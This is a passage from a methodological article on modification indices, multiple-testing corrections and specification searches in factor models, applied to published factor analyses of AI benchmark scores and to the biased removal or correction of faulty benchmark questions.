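The analyst could instead free the residual covariance of C and D. This model also fits perfectly, but now A and B have loadings of 0.837, C and D have loadings of 0.502, and the residual covariance is 0.108:

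A with B: 0.837 × 0.837 = 0.70

A with C: 0.837 × 0.502 = 0.42

C with D: 0.502 × 0.502 + 0.108 = 0.36

Both models have one degree of freedom and a χ² of zero, but the factor explains 49% of the variance in benchmark A in the first model and 70% in the second. A developer who wanted to call A an excellent measure of reasoning could get the higher figure by freeing a covariance between two other benchmarks.

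A residual covariance that really exists should be in the model, since leaving it out distorts the loadings. But freeing the wrong one also distorts the loadings, along with anything the analyst calculates from them, such as each system's estimated ability. Adding 37 covariances creates many more chances to make this mistake.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Never modifying a model would prevent these mistakes but leave existing faults in place, even in models that seem to fit. Meyer (2025), in *Characterizing Unsystematic Dispersion of Misfit in Structural Equation Models*, considers a sample of 401 cases and a model whose RMSEA is below 0.05 even at the upper end of its 90% confidence interval. The largest modification index can be no more than nine if the model has ten degrees of freedom, but it could be nearly 200 if the model has 120. Researchers therefore need some way to decide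 which large indices to act on.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the developer's 66 residual covariances, the level becomes 0.05/66, or 0.00076, and the threshold for a modification index rises from 3.84 to about 11.3. If the one-factor model is correct, the chance of freeing any covariance is then at most about 5%. In the earlier example with 200 systems, the developer's three changes lowered χ² by 32 in total. Three changes that each passed the corrected threshold would have lowered it by about 34 or more, so at least one of the developer's changes would have failed.

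Green, Thompson and Babyak (1998), in *A Monte Carlo Investigation of Methods for Controlling Type I Errors*, compared the Bonferroni correction with two alternatives on simulated factor models. Testing every parameter at the 5% level produced too many false additions, and a simultaneous test procedure was too conservative. The Bonferroni correction came closest to the intended error rate, especially when they adjusted it for the number of parameters tested at each step.

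A Scheffé-type rule, such as Hancock's 1999 sequential procedure, covers every change an analyst might make, even those not listed beforehand. In its basic form, a change counts as significant only if it lowers χ² by more than the critical value for all the model's degrees of freedom. In the developer's case, that value is about 72, and all three changes would have fallen well short of it. The rule suits an analyst who can't say how many parameters were candidates, but it will miss most real faults of ordinary size.

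Correcting for multiple tests reduces false positives, but even the milder corrections miss real effects. Cribbie (2000), in *Evaluating the importance of individual parameters in structural equation modeling*, simulated samples of 200 cases from a model with ten covariances between factors, three of which were truly zero. Testing each covariance at the 5% level produced at least one false positive in 18.8% of samples and detected each real covariance 74.5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction lowered these rates to 1.7% and 51.5%. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false, produced at least one false positive in 9.9% of samples and detected each real covariance 65.1% of the time. Cribbie tested parameters already in the model, but an analyst deciding what to add faces the same trade-off.

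None of these corrections helps researchers avoid freeing the wrong parameter when the misfit is real. In Newsom's self-esteem data, the Bonferroni threshold for 15 covariances is about 8.6, and the modification indices for three of the four competing covariances still exceed it. Exceeding the threshold makes it less likely that the misfit is noise, but it doesn't show which of the three to free or whether the real problem is a missing factor.

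### Choosing by size or by theory

Saris, Satorra and van der Veld advise combining the modification index with the expected parameter change (EPC) and the test's power. Their advice addresses a different problem, the index's dependence on sample size. It is less clear that the EPC is good at picking the right parameter. Kaplan reported in 1989 that large modification indices tended to point to implausible parameters and large EPCs to plausible ones. But in Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen's simulations, where the missing parameters were known, the largest standardised EPC identified them less well than the largest modification index. The EPC probably works better as a check on a parameter that the index has already singled out, though even then it can be too large. When Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen fitted a five-factor model to 25 personality items answered by 500 people, the largest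 index was for the residual correlation between "Get angry easily" and "Get irritated easily". The standardised EPC was 0.85, but the estimate after they freed the parameter was 0.52.

Limiting the search to theoretically plausible parameters can help a great deal. In Green and Thompson's samples of 1,200, cutting the eligible parameters from 178 to 69 doubled the rate at which all four changes matched, from 39% to 78%. But the full-data search selected the same first four parameters from both lists, so the shorter list had excluded only parameters that competed with those four. If it had excluded one of the four, the restricted search could not have found that parameter and might have selected a substitute just as consistently. A shorter list makes the search more stable, but it makes the search more accurate only if the theory behind the list is right.

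Researchers also seem to rarely reject a change on theoretical grounds when the data favor it. The reviews by Breckler and by MacCallum and colleagues included 37 studies that acknowledged modifying a model, and Cribbie reports that only one of them declined a change because it made no theoretical sense. Cribbie quotes Steiger, who asked in 1990 how many researchers would ever fail to think of a justification for freeing a parameter.

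### Fresh data and rival models

Testing the modified model on cases that played no part in the search is the most direct remedy for capitalization on chance. Breckler recommends routinely dividing the sample, using one part to modify the model and the other to test it. In a strict version, the analyst carries over the parameter values from the first part as well as the model's structure, and calculates

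F(S₂, Σ̂₁)

where F is the discrepancy function from the first section, S₂ is the covariance matrix in the second part of the sample and Σ̂₁ is the matrix implied by the estimates from the first. A parameter that fitted only noise in the first part will usually make this number larger, because the noise in the second part is different. The analyst can therefore compare the initial and modified models without a separate penalty for complexity.

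Splitting a sample leaves fewer cases for both the search and the test. Half of Breckler's median sample of 198 is 99 people, and MacCallum's 1986 searches with 100 cases never reached the true model. MacCallum and colleagues found that cross-validation results could be erratic, and Silva Díaz (2025), in *Specification Search in Structural Equation Modeling with SEM Forests*, notes that this happened with both small and medium-sized samples. A modified model that passes on one small test half may fail on another. Researchers with a few hundred cases would do better to collect a new sample than to split the one they have.

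Some checks look like a test on new data but reuse the data that suggested the change. Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen checked their modified personality model by estimating how well it would predict each person's answers from everyone else's, and found a clear improvement. This guards against overfitting in the parameter estimates, but not in the choice of which parameter to add, because they had used all 500 people to make that choice. That hardly matters here, since the modification index was 118 and the two items mean almost the same thing, but it would matter for an index of 10.

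MacCallum and colleagues preferred to avoid the search by specifying several rival models before seeing the data. The developer might specify a one-factor model, a model with separate factors for mathematics and language, and a model in which benchmarks from the same source share a residual covariance. Readers then know how many models were considered, particularly if the developer preregisters them, and each model reflects an idea that someone had before seeing the results.

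This removes the hidden search but not all the uncertainty. Preacher and Merkle (2012) note that researchers tend to treat the choice among models as free of error, when another sample might favour a different one. Silva Díaz cites their finding that the Bayesian information criterion, a common measure that weighs fit against the number of parameters, can vary substantially between samples even when the samples are large. The rival models may also all be wrong, or impossible to tell apart. Breckler shows that one published model of attitudes and behaviour had at least 26 equivalent models with identical fit, including one that reversed the direction of causation. Only one of the 72 articles he reviewed mentioned a specific equivalent model.

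### Newer search methods

Bayesian estimation produces a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, so Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen calculate a distribution of modification indices as well. For each set of plausible values, they compute the index for the real data and for artificial data generated from the model. The proportion of sets in which the artificial data produce an index at least as large as the real one is called a posterior predictive p-value. If it is small, the restriction is probably wrong.

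They tested the method on 30,000 simulated data sets with 100 to 500 cases. The true model had three factors with four items each and, in most conditions, one or two extra parameters that the fitted model left out. When the fitted model omitted a loading of 0.3, that loading had the largest index at least 58% of the time with 100 cases and at least 80% of the time with more cases. An omitted residual correlation of 0.3 was harder to find. It had the largest index in 27% to 57% of data sets and one of the five largest in 62% to 96%. These are good results for a search through 90 possible parameters, but the fitted model was otherwise exactly right, and modification indices work best in that situation.

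Searching can still produce false positives with the Bayesian version. In some conditions where the true residual correlation was zero, the search occasionally flagged it. When it did, the average posterior predictive p-value was between 0.03 and 0.05, which most analysts would read as evidence of a real effect. The average error in the correlation's standardised EPC was about 0.25 with 100 cases and 0.12 with 500. Garnier-Villarreal and Jorgensen advise using these statistics as additional information, not as the basis for the decision.

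Silva Díaz describes Tabu search, which tries combinations of parameters instead of adding them one at a time. It can recover from a bad first change, but it also compares more models on the same sample, so its best model needs testing on new data at least as much as a model built one parameter at a time.

Silva Díaz also tested whether SEM forests, which Brandmaier and colleagues proposed in 2016, can find influences outside the model, which modification indices cannot detect. For AI benchmarks, these might include a system's release date or developer. The software repeatedly draws part of the sample and uses outside variables to split it into groups with different parameter values. It then shuffles each variable among the cases left out of each draw and measures how much worse the model predicts them. If shuffling makes little difference, the variable probably doesn't matter. In simulations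 with 1,000 cases and strong effects (standardised coefficients of 0.5), the method found the omitted variables without flagging irrelevant ones. A benchmark developer with scores for only a few hundred systems might miss weaker influences.

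## Modification indices applied to AI benchmark scores

Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues as the first factor study of language models. The early studies had little data. Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors to the scores of 29 models and got a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both far outside the usual limits. Researchers can now get scores for thousands of models from public leaderboards, and at least two groups have applied modification indices to them. One group used the indices to change a factor model that fitted badly, and the other averaged them over hundreds of analyses to find what the benchmarks share that the factors leave out.

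### A planned model and its replacement

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac asked whether language models have a general ability, as people seem to, meaning that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the rest. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard in March 2024, so their results describe systems much weaker than today's. After removing apparent near-duplicates, they reported results for 591 models on 12 tests, nine of them from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Following a theory of human intelligence, they assigned three tests to each of four abilities: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge.

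Before fitting any statistical model, the researchers calculated how well success on each question correlated with the total score on its test, and for some tests they dropped questions that did not correlate positively. Stronger AI models do no better on such a question than weaker ones, either because the answer key may be wrong or because the question may measure something else. In either case, the remaining questions correlate with one another more strongly than the full set did, so the revision depended on the results. The researchers disclosed it in a footnote.

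They then tried several models in turn.

| Model | Why they tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four abilities under one general factor | Planned from theory | Impossible negative variances for two abilities |
| One exploratory factor | A test for the number of factors gave one | TLI 0.814 |
| Two exploratory factors | One factor fitted badly | TLI 0.870, one loading of 1.07, factors correlated at 0.78 |
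| General factor, a knowledge-and-reading factor and two residual correlations | The exploratory results and two high observed correlations | They then checked its modification indices |
| The same with a third residual correlation | Modification indices | χ² = 250.42 on 44 degrees of freedom |

The TLI, or Tucker-Lewis index, resembles the CFI but compares ratios of χ² to degrees of freedom:

TLI = (χ²₀/df₀ − χ²/df) / (χ²₀/df₀ − 1)

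Ilić and Gignac wanted at least 0.95.

The planned model treats each ability as partly a product of the general factor and partly distinct. For two abilities, the software estimated the variance of the distinct part as less than zero, which would mean that the general factor explained more than all of the ability's variance. The correlations suggest that the plan failed because its four-way grouping had little support in the data. The three fluid-reasoning tests correlate with one another at 0.55 on average, but with the nine other tests at 0.68. HellaSwag, classed as a reasoning test, asks for the most likely continuation of a short scene. It correlates at 0.95 with the reading test WinoGrande.

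The replacement was a bifactor model, in which every test depends directly on a general factor and some tests also depend on a narrower factor uncorrelated with it. Ilić and Gignac let the residuals of HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlate, and did the same for two history tests, because the observed correlations were 0.95 and 0.97. But a high observed correlation between two tests isn't evidence that their residuals correlate. Two of the knowledge tests correlate at 0.99, yet Ilić and Gignac left their residuals uncorrelated, presumably because the factors already explained the association.

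They added the third residual correlation, between two mathematics tests, after looking at the modification indices. This addition is easy to justify, since both tests contain elementary mathematics questions from MMLU and both were meant to measure quantitative knowledge. However, one of the fluid-reasoning tests also consists of elementary mathematics questions from MMLU, and it correlates with one of these two tests at only 0.35, the lowest of all 66 pairs. If the modification index for that pair had been large, the shared source would have justified adding a residual correlation there just as well.

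### How they judged the final fit

The final model had a CFI of 0.984, a TLI of 0.977 and an RMSEA of 0.089, which was above the upper limit of 0.08 that Ilić and Gignac had set. They accepted the model anyway because its standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), which measures the typical gap between observed and implied correlations, was only 0.025. They cited simulations in which the RMSEA, unlike the SRMR, was too sensitive to residual correlations missing from the model.

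This argument has some merit, because a typical gap of 0.025 is small and tests with high loadings can make a harmless error look serious. But if missing residual correlations explain the high RMSEA, the model still has the kind of fault that the researchers had already repaired three times, and nothing in the data justified stopping at three. They also made this argument after seeing which index had failed. Kearns uses a looser limit of 0.10 and calls the fit acceptable.

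Ilić and Gignac deserve credit for reporting the failed plan, the unsuccessful alternatives, the use of modification indices and the missed cutoff, and for posting their data and scripts. They also say plainly that they found one narrower factor instead of the four they expected. Later descriptions can omit these details. Kearns at one point describes their model as confirmatory, with the capabilities specified in advance, but reports elsewhere in the thesis that the planned grouping failed.

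### What the search could have produced

Ilić and Gignac calculated the correlations between tests before fitting any factor model, so the search did not produce the strong association between them. All 66 correlations are positive, and their average is 0.73. An average that high guarantees a dominant dimension, because the largest principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) must account for at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75%, of the total variance.

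Questions were dropped before the correlations were calculated, which may have raised the correlations. Dropping questions couldn't have created correlations where there were none, because each question was selected by its agreement with its own test, not with the other eleven. HellaSwag, which kept all 10,042 of its questions, still correlates strongly with the knowledge tests.

Chance did not produce most of the improvement in fit either. The reported indices imply a χ² of roughly 2,000 for the one-factor model, against 250 for the final model, which has ten more free parameters. In pure noise, the ten largest modification indices would typically add up to a few dozen. Even if similarity among the AI models had made every χ² ten times too large, the improvement would still be well above what noise would produce.

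The third residual correlation, added because of a modification index, probably had little effect on whether the model's fit was judged acceptable. Working back from the reported CFI, adding it would have had to lower χ² by about 440 to raise the CFI from below 0.95 to its final value. That would require a residual correlation of about 0.7, which is implausibly large for these two tests. For the TLI, the required drop in χ² is about 240. The model would almost certainly have met the CFI and TLI cutoffs without the change, and it failed the RMSEA cutoff even with it. The earlier, less formal choices, especially the bifactor structure, did much more to make a failing model acceptable.

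Those choices could also have produced some of the more specific findings. Ilić and Gignac report that a composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96, and they discuss why mathematics might be a good indicator of general ability. But their model has a separate factor for knowledge and reading and none for mathematics. Five of the six tests outside that separate factor are mathematical, so the general factor has to account for nearly everything those five share. If the model had included a mathematics factor and no knowledge factor, the general factor would probably have reflected knowledge more. The raw correlations are consistent with this, since the health-knowledge test has an average correlation of 0.83 with the other eleven tests, compared with 0.76 for the mathematics composite.

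The share of variance that the general factor explains, estimated at 65.6%, also depends on how much the model assigns to the other factor. The evidence for a strong common dimension is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact size or its resemblance to mathematical ability.

Ilić and Gignac repeated the analysis on two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 AI models, and got very similar results. This is a useful check on how they removed duplicates, but it isn't a replication, because the samples share models. The sample of 2,415 includes all 591 models from the main analysis. The 1,599 also came from those 2,415, so the two smaller samples probably overlap heavily. Testing the final statistical model on the leftover AI models wouldn't help much, because the filter excluded them for resembling models it kept. A proper test would need AI model families that did not exist in March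 2024.

### Why related models are not independent cases

The formulas for χ² and the modification index assume that each case is drawn independently from a population, but leaderboard entries are often related. Many are fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further. Others are merges, which combine the parameters of several models, or quantised versions, which store the same parameters less precisely. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and skews the results towards the model families with the most entries.

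As an extreme case, suppose a leaderboard lists 100 unrelated models and someone uploads four exact copies of each. The correlations between benchmarks stay the same, but N rises from 100 to 500, so χ² and every modification index become about five times as large. An index that would have been 0.77 reaches the usual threshold of 3.84. If the factor model is correct, 38% of its indices will exceed the threshold instead of 5%. Among 66 residual covariances, that means about 25 false positives instead of 3.3. Fine-tunes differ from their base models, so the real inflation is smaller, but the output doesn't show how large it is.

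Relatedness among entries can also change the correlations. If half the entries descend from one base model, the analysis largely describes how that model's descendants differ from one another. For instance, careless fine-tuning might lower all of a model's scores together. Many such entries would strengthen a general factor that has little to do with differences between independently developed systems.

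Ilić and Gignac tried to deal with this by removing models of the same size with similar names. They treated two names as too similar if 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one into the other. But names don't reliably show whether models are related. Any two names shorter than 20 characters are within 20 edits of each other, so the rule can discard unrelated models. It can also keep two fine-tunes of the same base model if their uploaders chose long, different names.

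Hardy and colleagues used a later version of the leaderboard, in which the 4,281 entries they could use belong to only 54 broad families. In a separate analysis, the contributor (roughly, the account that submitted a model and the availability of its files) accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. They adjust for contributors in that analysis and in their regressions, but describe no such adjustment for the factor models, so the significance tests for those models probably overstate the evidence. One remedy would be to resample whole families instead of individual entries, and to test predictions on families not used to fit the model.

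### Mapping shared error without changing the model

Hardy and colleagues had answers, scored right or wrong, from 4,287 models to more than 20,000 questions in six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), following instructions (IFEval) and reasoning about long stories (MuSR). A factor model of all the questions would be too large to fit, so they drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted their factor models to those questions, and repeated this 400 times.

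They compared six structures every time:

- a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark
- a single general factor
- benchmark factors that all depend on a general factor
- benchmark factors that correlate freely
- a bifactor model, with a general factor and uncorrelated benchmark factors
- a more flexible bifactor model, whose benchmark factors can correlate with one another

Hardy and colleagues' method is closer to the comparison of rival models that MacCallum and colleagues preferred than to a forward search. They calculated modification indices for the possible residual covariances and cross-loadings in each structure, but did not free the parameter with the largest index and repeat the search. Instead, they averaged the standardised expected parameter changes over the 400 draws and looked for patterns between benchmarks. A set of 30 questions has 435 pairs, so a search through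 any single draw would have turned up many large indices by chance. A chance result for two particular questions has little effect on an average over hundreds of draws, while a problem that affects many questions from the same two benchmarks recurs across draws and remains visible in the average.

The averaging is limited because every draw used new questions but the same population of language models. If those models share some peculiarity, perhaps because so many descend from the same few base models, it will appear in draw after draw and look like a stable property of the benchmarks.

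All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks go together, and associations between residuals remained even in the best-fitting ones. The clearest exception was between IFEval and MuSR, where the models predicted a stronger association than the data contained. An omitted trait, such as the ability to keep to an answer format in the earlier example, can have this effect too. In Hardy and colleagues' mathematics, a trait z that affects one question by an amount b₁ and another by b₂ adds a residual covariance of

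b₁ × b₂ × Var(z)

The covariance is negative if the trait helps with one question and hurts with the other. For example, if the effects are 0.4 and −0.3 and the trait's variance is one, the covariance is −0.12.

Having been trained to follow instructions might be such a trait. In a separate regression, models that used a chat template, a fixed conversation format that usually comes with instruction training, scored 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that some training methods may make models more obedient to instructions but less flexible in their reasoning. The MuSR estimate was much less stable than the IFEval one, and they caution against causal conclusions. Still, they learned more by looking for an explanation in information about the models than they would have by freeing the covariance.

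### What happened when they shuffled the labels

Hardy and colleagues tested how much of each structure's fit came from flexibility alone by refitting the models after randomly reassigning questions to benchmarks. A "mathematics" factor might then cover a random mixture of mathematics, science and story questions. Each benchmark kept the same number of questions, so the models had as many parameters as before. If a structure fits well because the benchmarks measure distinct things, shuffling the questions should make its fit much worse.

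The table gives average CFIs, calculated from their regression results. Shuffling can't affect the single-factor model, which makes no use of the labels.

| Structure | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.344 | 0.113 |
| One general factor | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Benchmark factors under a general factor | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.804 | 0.779 |
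| Plain bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| Flexible bifactor | 0.886 | 0.869 |

The flexible bifactor model fits better with shuffled benchmark labels than the plain bifactor model does with the correct ones. Its CFI exceeds that of a single-factor model by 0.126 with the correct labels and 0.109 with shuffled labels, so about 87% of the advantage remains when the grouping is random, compared with about 45% for the plain bifactor model. Someone who saw only the CFIs for the correct labels might have taken the flexible model as strong support for six distinct but related benchmark abilities, even though most of its advantage did not depend on which benchmark a question came from.

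Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels explain only part of what questions share beyond general ability, because different benchmarks use common formats and test overlapping skills. The control can't show whether the extra factors capture real patterns that cross the labels or are just flexible enough to fit whatever associations are present. But it does show that a better fit is poor evidence for the particular grouping, and any researcher with item-level data can run the same check.

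None of the six structures reaches the customary CFI threshold of 0.95, but five have an average RMSEA below 0.06 and would pass on that index. Ilić and Gignac's model passed on CFI but failed on RMSEA, so in both studies whether a model passes can depend on the index.

### The best-fitting model predicted poorly

Hardy and colleagues also tested how well each structure predicted held-out answers. They measured this mainly with the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their summary figures for the two bifactor models differ in size, partly because some are medians over the draws and others are averages from regressions.

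| Measure | Plain bifactor | Flexible bifactor |
|---|---|---|
| CFI, median | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| CFI, average | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Held-out AUC, median | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Held-out AUC, average | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Held-out absolute error, median | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Held-out absolute error, average | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.32 to 0.36 |

The flexible model fits better and has a lower AUC on every summary. It is less certain how much worse its predictions are, because they look barely better than guessing by the medians but mediocre by the averages. Its median absolute error is no worse than the plain model's, but its average absolute error is worse, which suggests that it fails badly in some draws and does well enough in others.

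The usual statistics did not show this. In every draw, the likelihood ratio test favoured the flexible model over the plain one, as did the Bayesian information criterion, even though it penalises extra parameters. Hardy and colleagues preferred the plain model because it balanced fit with prediction and simplicity. They treated the flexible one as an upper limit on how well such a model could fit.

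Good prediction doesn't show that the plain bifactor structure is correct either. The model with uncorrelated benchmark factors has a median CFI of only 0.31, yet its median AUC is 0.90, almost the same as the plain bifactor model's. The two structures with freely correlated factors predicted badly, but AUC hardly distinguishes among the others. Hardy and colleagues add that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor, and that nobody has established whether the same is true for language models.

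The choice of statistical model matters most at the top of a leaderboard. When AI models were ranked by general ability, after adjusting for size, training type and contributor, about 90% of the original top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Model size and predictions for unseen tasks

Ilić and Gignac's general factor might simply reflect the size of the language models, as Kearns argues using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 of the BBH tasks. An ordinary factor model of these scores had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variance. Kearns then transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with ability and made the factors depend on the number of parameters in each language model. Three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concluded that the dominant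 factor had been an illusion created by size.

A comparison in the thesis undermines this conclusion. With the transformed scores but no information about size, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Size clearly matters, but it leaves a lot unexplained. After Kearns adjusted for it, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, or about 29% of the variance.

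The thesis is more useful for its test of prediction. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the missing task. Kearns then predicted the remaining 20% of models' scores on that task. This is harder than predicting scores for a random fifth of the models, because it requires extrapolating to better performance than any in the training data. A spurious residual covariance would also be unlikely to improve these predictions.

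The factor-based method had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. It beat size alone on all 19 tasks, which is further evidence that the factors contain more than size. The evidence that it beats principal components is much weaker. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a coin toss would do at least that well about 18% of the time. One task, working out when someone was free to do something, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), although the thesis elsewhere presents it as an improvement.

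Even this test was not entirely independent of the data used to build the model. Kearns chose the number of factors by analysing all 19 tasks together, including each one later left out. All the tasks also come from one benchmark, and fine-tunes of the same base model could appear in both the training and test groups.

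## Removing or correcting test questions after models have been scored

A developer who drops a test question because AI models did badly on it is acting much like an analyst who frees a parameter because a statistical model fits badly. The developer looks first at the most suspicious failures, as the analyst looks first at the largest modification index. Both then report the improved result from the same data they used to choose the change.

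The developer often has better grounds for a change than the modeller does, though. If an answer key gives 54 for 7 × 8, anyone can show that it is wrong without looking at any scores, whereas much of the case for a residual covariance usually comes from the misfit itself. Faults in software tests can sometimes be demonstrated in a similar way. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training AI agents. Two AI systems did the auditing, and to show that a test was too strict, they had to write a specific alternative fix and run it to confirm that the test rejected it. They judged the tests too strict for 1,091 tasks. But running the code can't settle whether the rejected fix was a reasonable answer to the task, and for 128 of the 1,091 only one of the two systems upheld the verdict.

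An analyst who frees a parameter loses a degree of freedom, which is a small penalty. A test score has no equivalent, so a developer can remove questions without any such penalty, and the new percentage looks as reliable as the old one.

Even genuine corrections can be part of a search that overfits one set of results. *EvalBuilder* (2026) describes a run in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 built a 50-task programming benchmark for ranking other models and kept revising it after seeing how a visible group of them scored. It replaced tasks, corrected wrong reference answers and added a penalty to the grader. The share of visible model pairs that the benchmark ranked correctly rose from 0.35 to 0.80, but the confirmed figure for the finished benchmark was 0.60. Because this single run combined several kinds of change, it doesn't show how much the corrected answers contributed to the gap.

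### When reviewers check only one model's failures

Suppose models A and B each answer 350 of 500 questions correctly. Reviewers working for A's developer check the 150 questions A got wrong, find that 15 are faulty and remove them. B had answered 6 of those 15 correctly according to the original key, so it loses those points. On the remaining 485 questions, A scores 72.2% and B 70.9%.

All 15 removals may be justified, but A's lead could still come entirely from the choice of which questions to check. If B's failures are faulty just as often, they also include 15 bad questions. Both models failed nine of these, which the reviewers have already removed. Only A got credit for the other six, and removing them would bring the two models level again.

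Neither check would find a wrong key that both models' answers matched, because nobody looks at a question that both models passed. The last row of the table assumes five such questions.

| Questions reviewed | Questions left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 350 (70.0%) | 350 (70.0%) |
| A's failures | 485 | 350 (72.2%) | 344 (70.9%) |
| Both models' failures | 479 | 344 (71.8%) | 344 (71.8%) |
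| All questions | 474 | 339 (71.5%) | 339 (71.5%) |

If reviewers check only the questions that model A got wrong, removing some of those questions can't lower A's score. A rise in A's score is therefore no evidence that A was underrated compared with model B.

Correcting the answer key can change scores more than removing the faulty questions. If A had answered all 15 faulty questions correctly, it would score 365 of 500, or 73.0%. B would lose the 6 points it got by matching the wrong key and could gain at most 9, so it would score between 68.8% and 70.6%.

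Reviewing only the questions a model failed can still make its individual score more accurate. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 40 of them with wrong answer keys, and a model answers 70% of the 960 sound questions correctly. If it also matches 10 of the wrong keys by accident, it scores 682 of 1,000, or 68.2%. Removing the 30 faulty questions it failed gives 682 of 970, or 70.3%, much closer to the true 70%. But if it had matched 30 of the wrong keys, it would have scored 70.2%, and the same kind of review would have moved its score further from the true value, to 70.9%.

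The damage depends on how often a model gets credit it hasn't earned on a faulty question. This should be rare when the answer is a long number. It is more likely in a multiple-choice test, in a programming test that accepts incomplete work, or when the model's training data included the wrong answer key.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) uses a careful scheme in which experts classify each apparent error as a mistake by the model, a mistake by the grader, or a defect in the question or reference solution. Only the first kind counts against the model. The scheme has no category for a wrong answer that was marked correct because it matched a wrong reference solution, so the regrading can only raise scores.

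### Finding faulty questions from patterns of answers

Reviewers can use many models' answers to decide which questions to check, rather than starting from one model's failures. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for selecting questions this way for experts to read.

They begin with the common practice of reporting one total score per model, and assume that this total contains everything the answers reveal about the model's ability. They also assume that, for a model of given ability, getting one question right doesn't affect its chances on another. They show that the answers must then follow the Rasch model, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

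pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

where θᵢ (theta) is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every question. If Xⱼ and Xₖ record whether a model answered questions j and k correctly, then across models

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ, pₖ) ≥ 0

because both probabilities rise with the same θ. A question that weak models tend to get right and strong models tend to get wrong violates this prediction, so it deserves a closer look.

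Truong and colleagues measure such violations with three statistics. Inter-item correlation is a question's average correlation with every other question. They use the tetrachoric version, which assumes that each right or wrong answer shows whether an underlying continuous quantity has crossed a threshold. The scalability coefficient compares the sum of the question's covariances with the other questions to what sampling noise would produce. Item-total correlation is the correlation between success on the question and the total score. All three should be positive, and lower values make the question more suspicious.

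One question in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices to two decimal places. A question in the safety test AIR-Bench asks for a stereotyped story about a woman, using the slang word "bird" for her. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

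The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the questions by tetrachoric correlation. Reviewers, including two medical professionals for the medical tests, then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 had real faults (84% precision).

That figure needs a baseline, because some benchmarks have so many faulty questions that a random sample would include plenty. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, about 30 were faulty, nearly all because of the grader. Precision also doesn't show how many faults the method missed. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as faulty, and each of the three measures found many of these quickly but then slowed down sharply.

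Some of the missed faults will be wrong answer keys that strong models agree with. If the best models all learned the same mistake from their training data, they will pass the question and weaker models will fail it, which produces the positive correlation expected of a sound question. A review of one strong model's failures would miss these faults too.

Flagging questions that correlate negatively with each other can catch sound ones. Truong and colleagues point out that two good questions can correlate negatively if a test measures several abilities. Hardy and colleagues' results suggest how this might happen. Models that used a chat template did better at following instructions and worse at reasoning about long stories, so a test that mixed the two skills might make some good questions look broken.

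Small samples of models also produce false alarms. With 80 unrelated models, a sound question whose true correlation with the total score is 0.1 has roughly a one in five chance of showing a negative correlation. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but many models share training data and designs, so the effective sample size is smaller.

### What happens if nobody reads the flagged questions

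Truong and colleagues use these measures to choose which questions experts should read. A developer in a hurry might instead delete every question with a low correlation without expert review. The test would then look more reliable whether or not the deleted questions were faulty.

Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, depends on the number of questions k and their average correlation r̄. In its standardised form it is

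α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

If 16 questions on a 20-question test correlate with one another at 0.20 and the other 4 correlate with nothing, the average correlation over all 190 pairs is 0.126 and alpha is 0.74. Deleting the 4 odd questions raises the average to 0.20 and alpha to 0.80. The improvement is the same whether those 4 questions had wrong keys or were the only good questions on geometry. Since the developer chose them for deletion because of their low correlations, the higher alpha is no evidence that the deletions were right.

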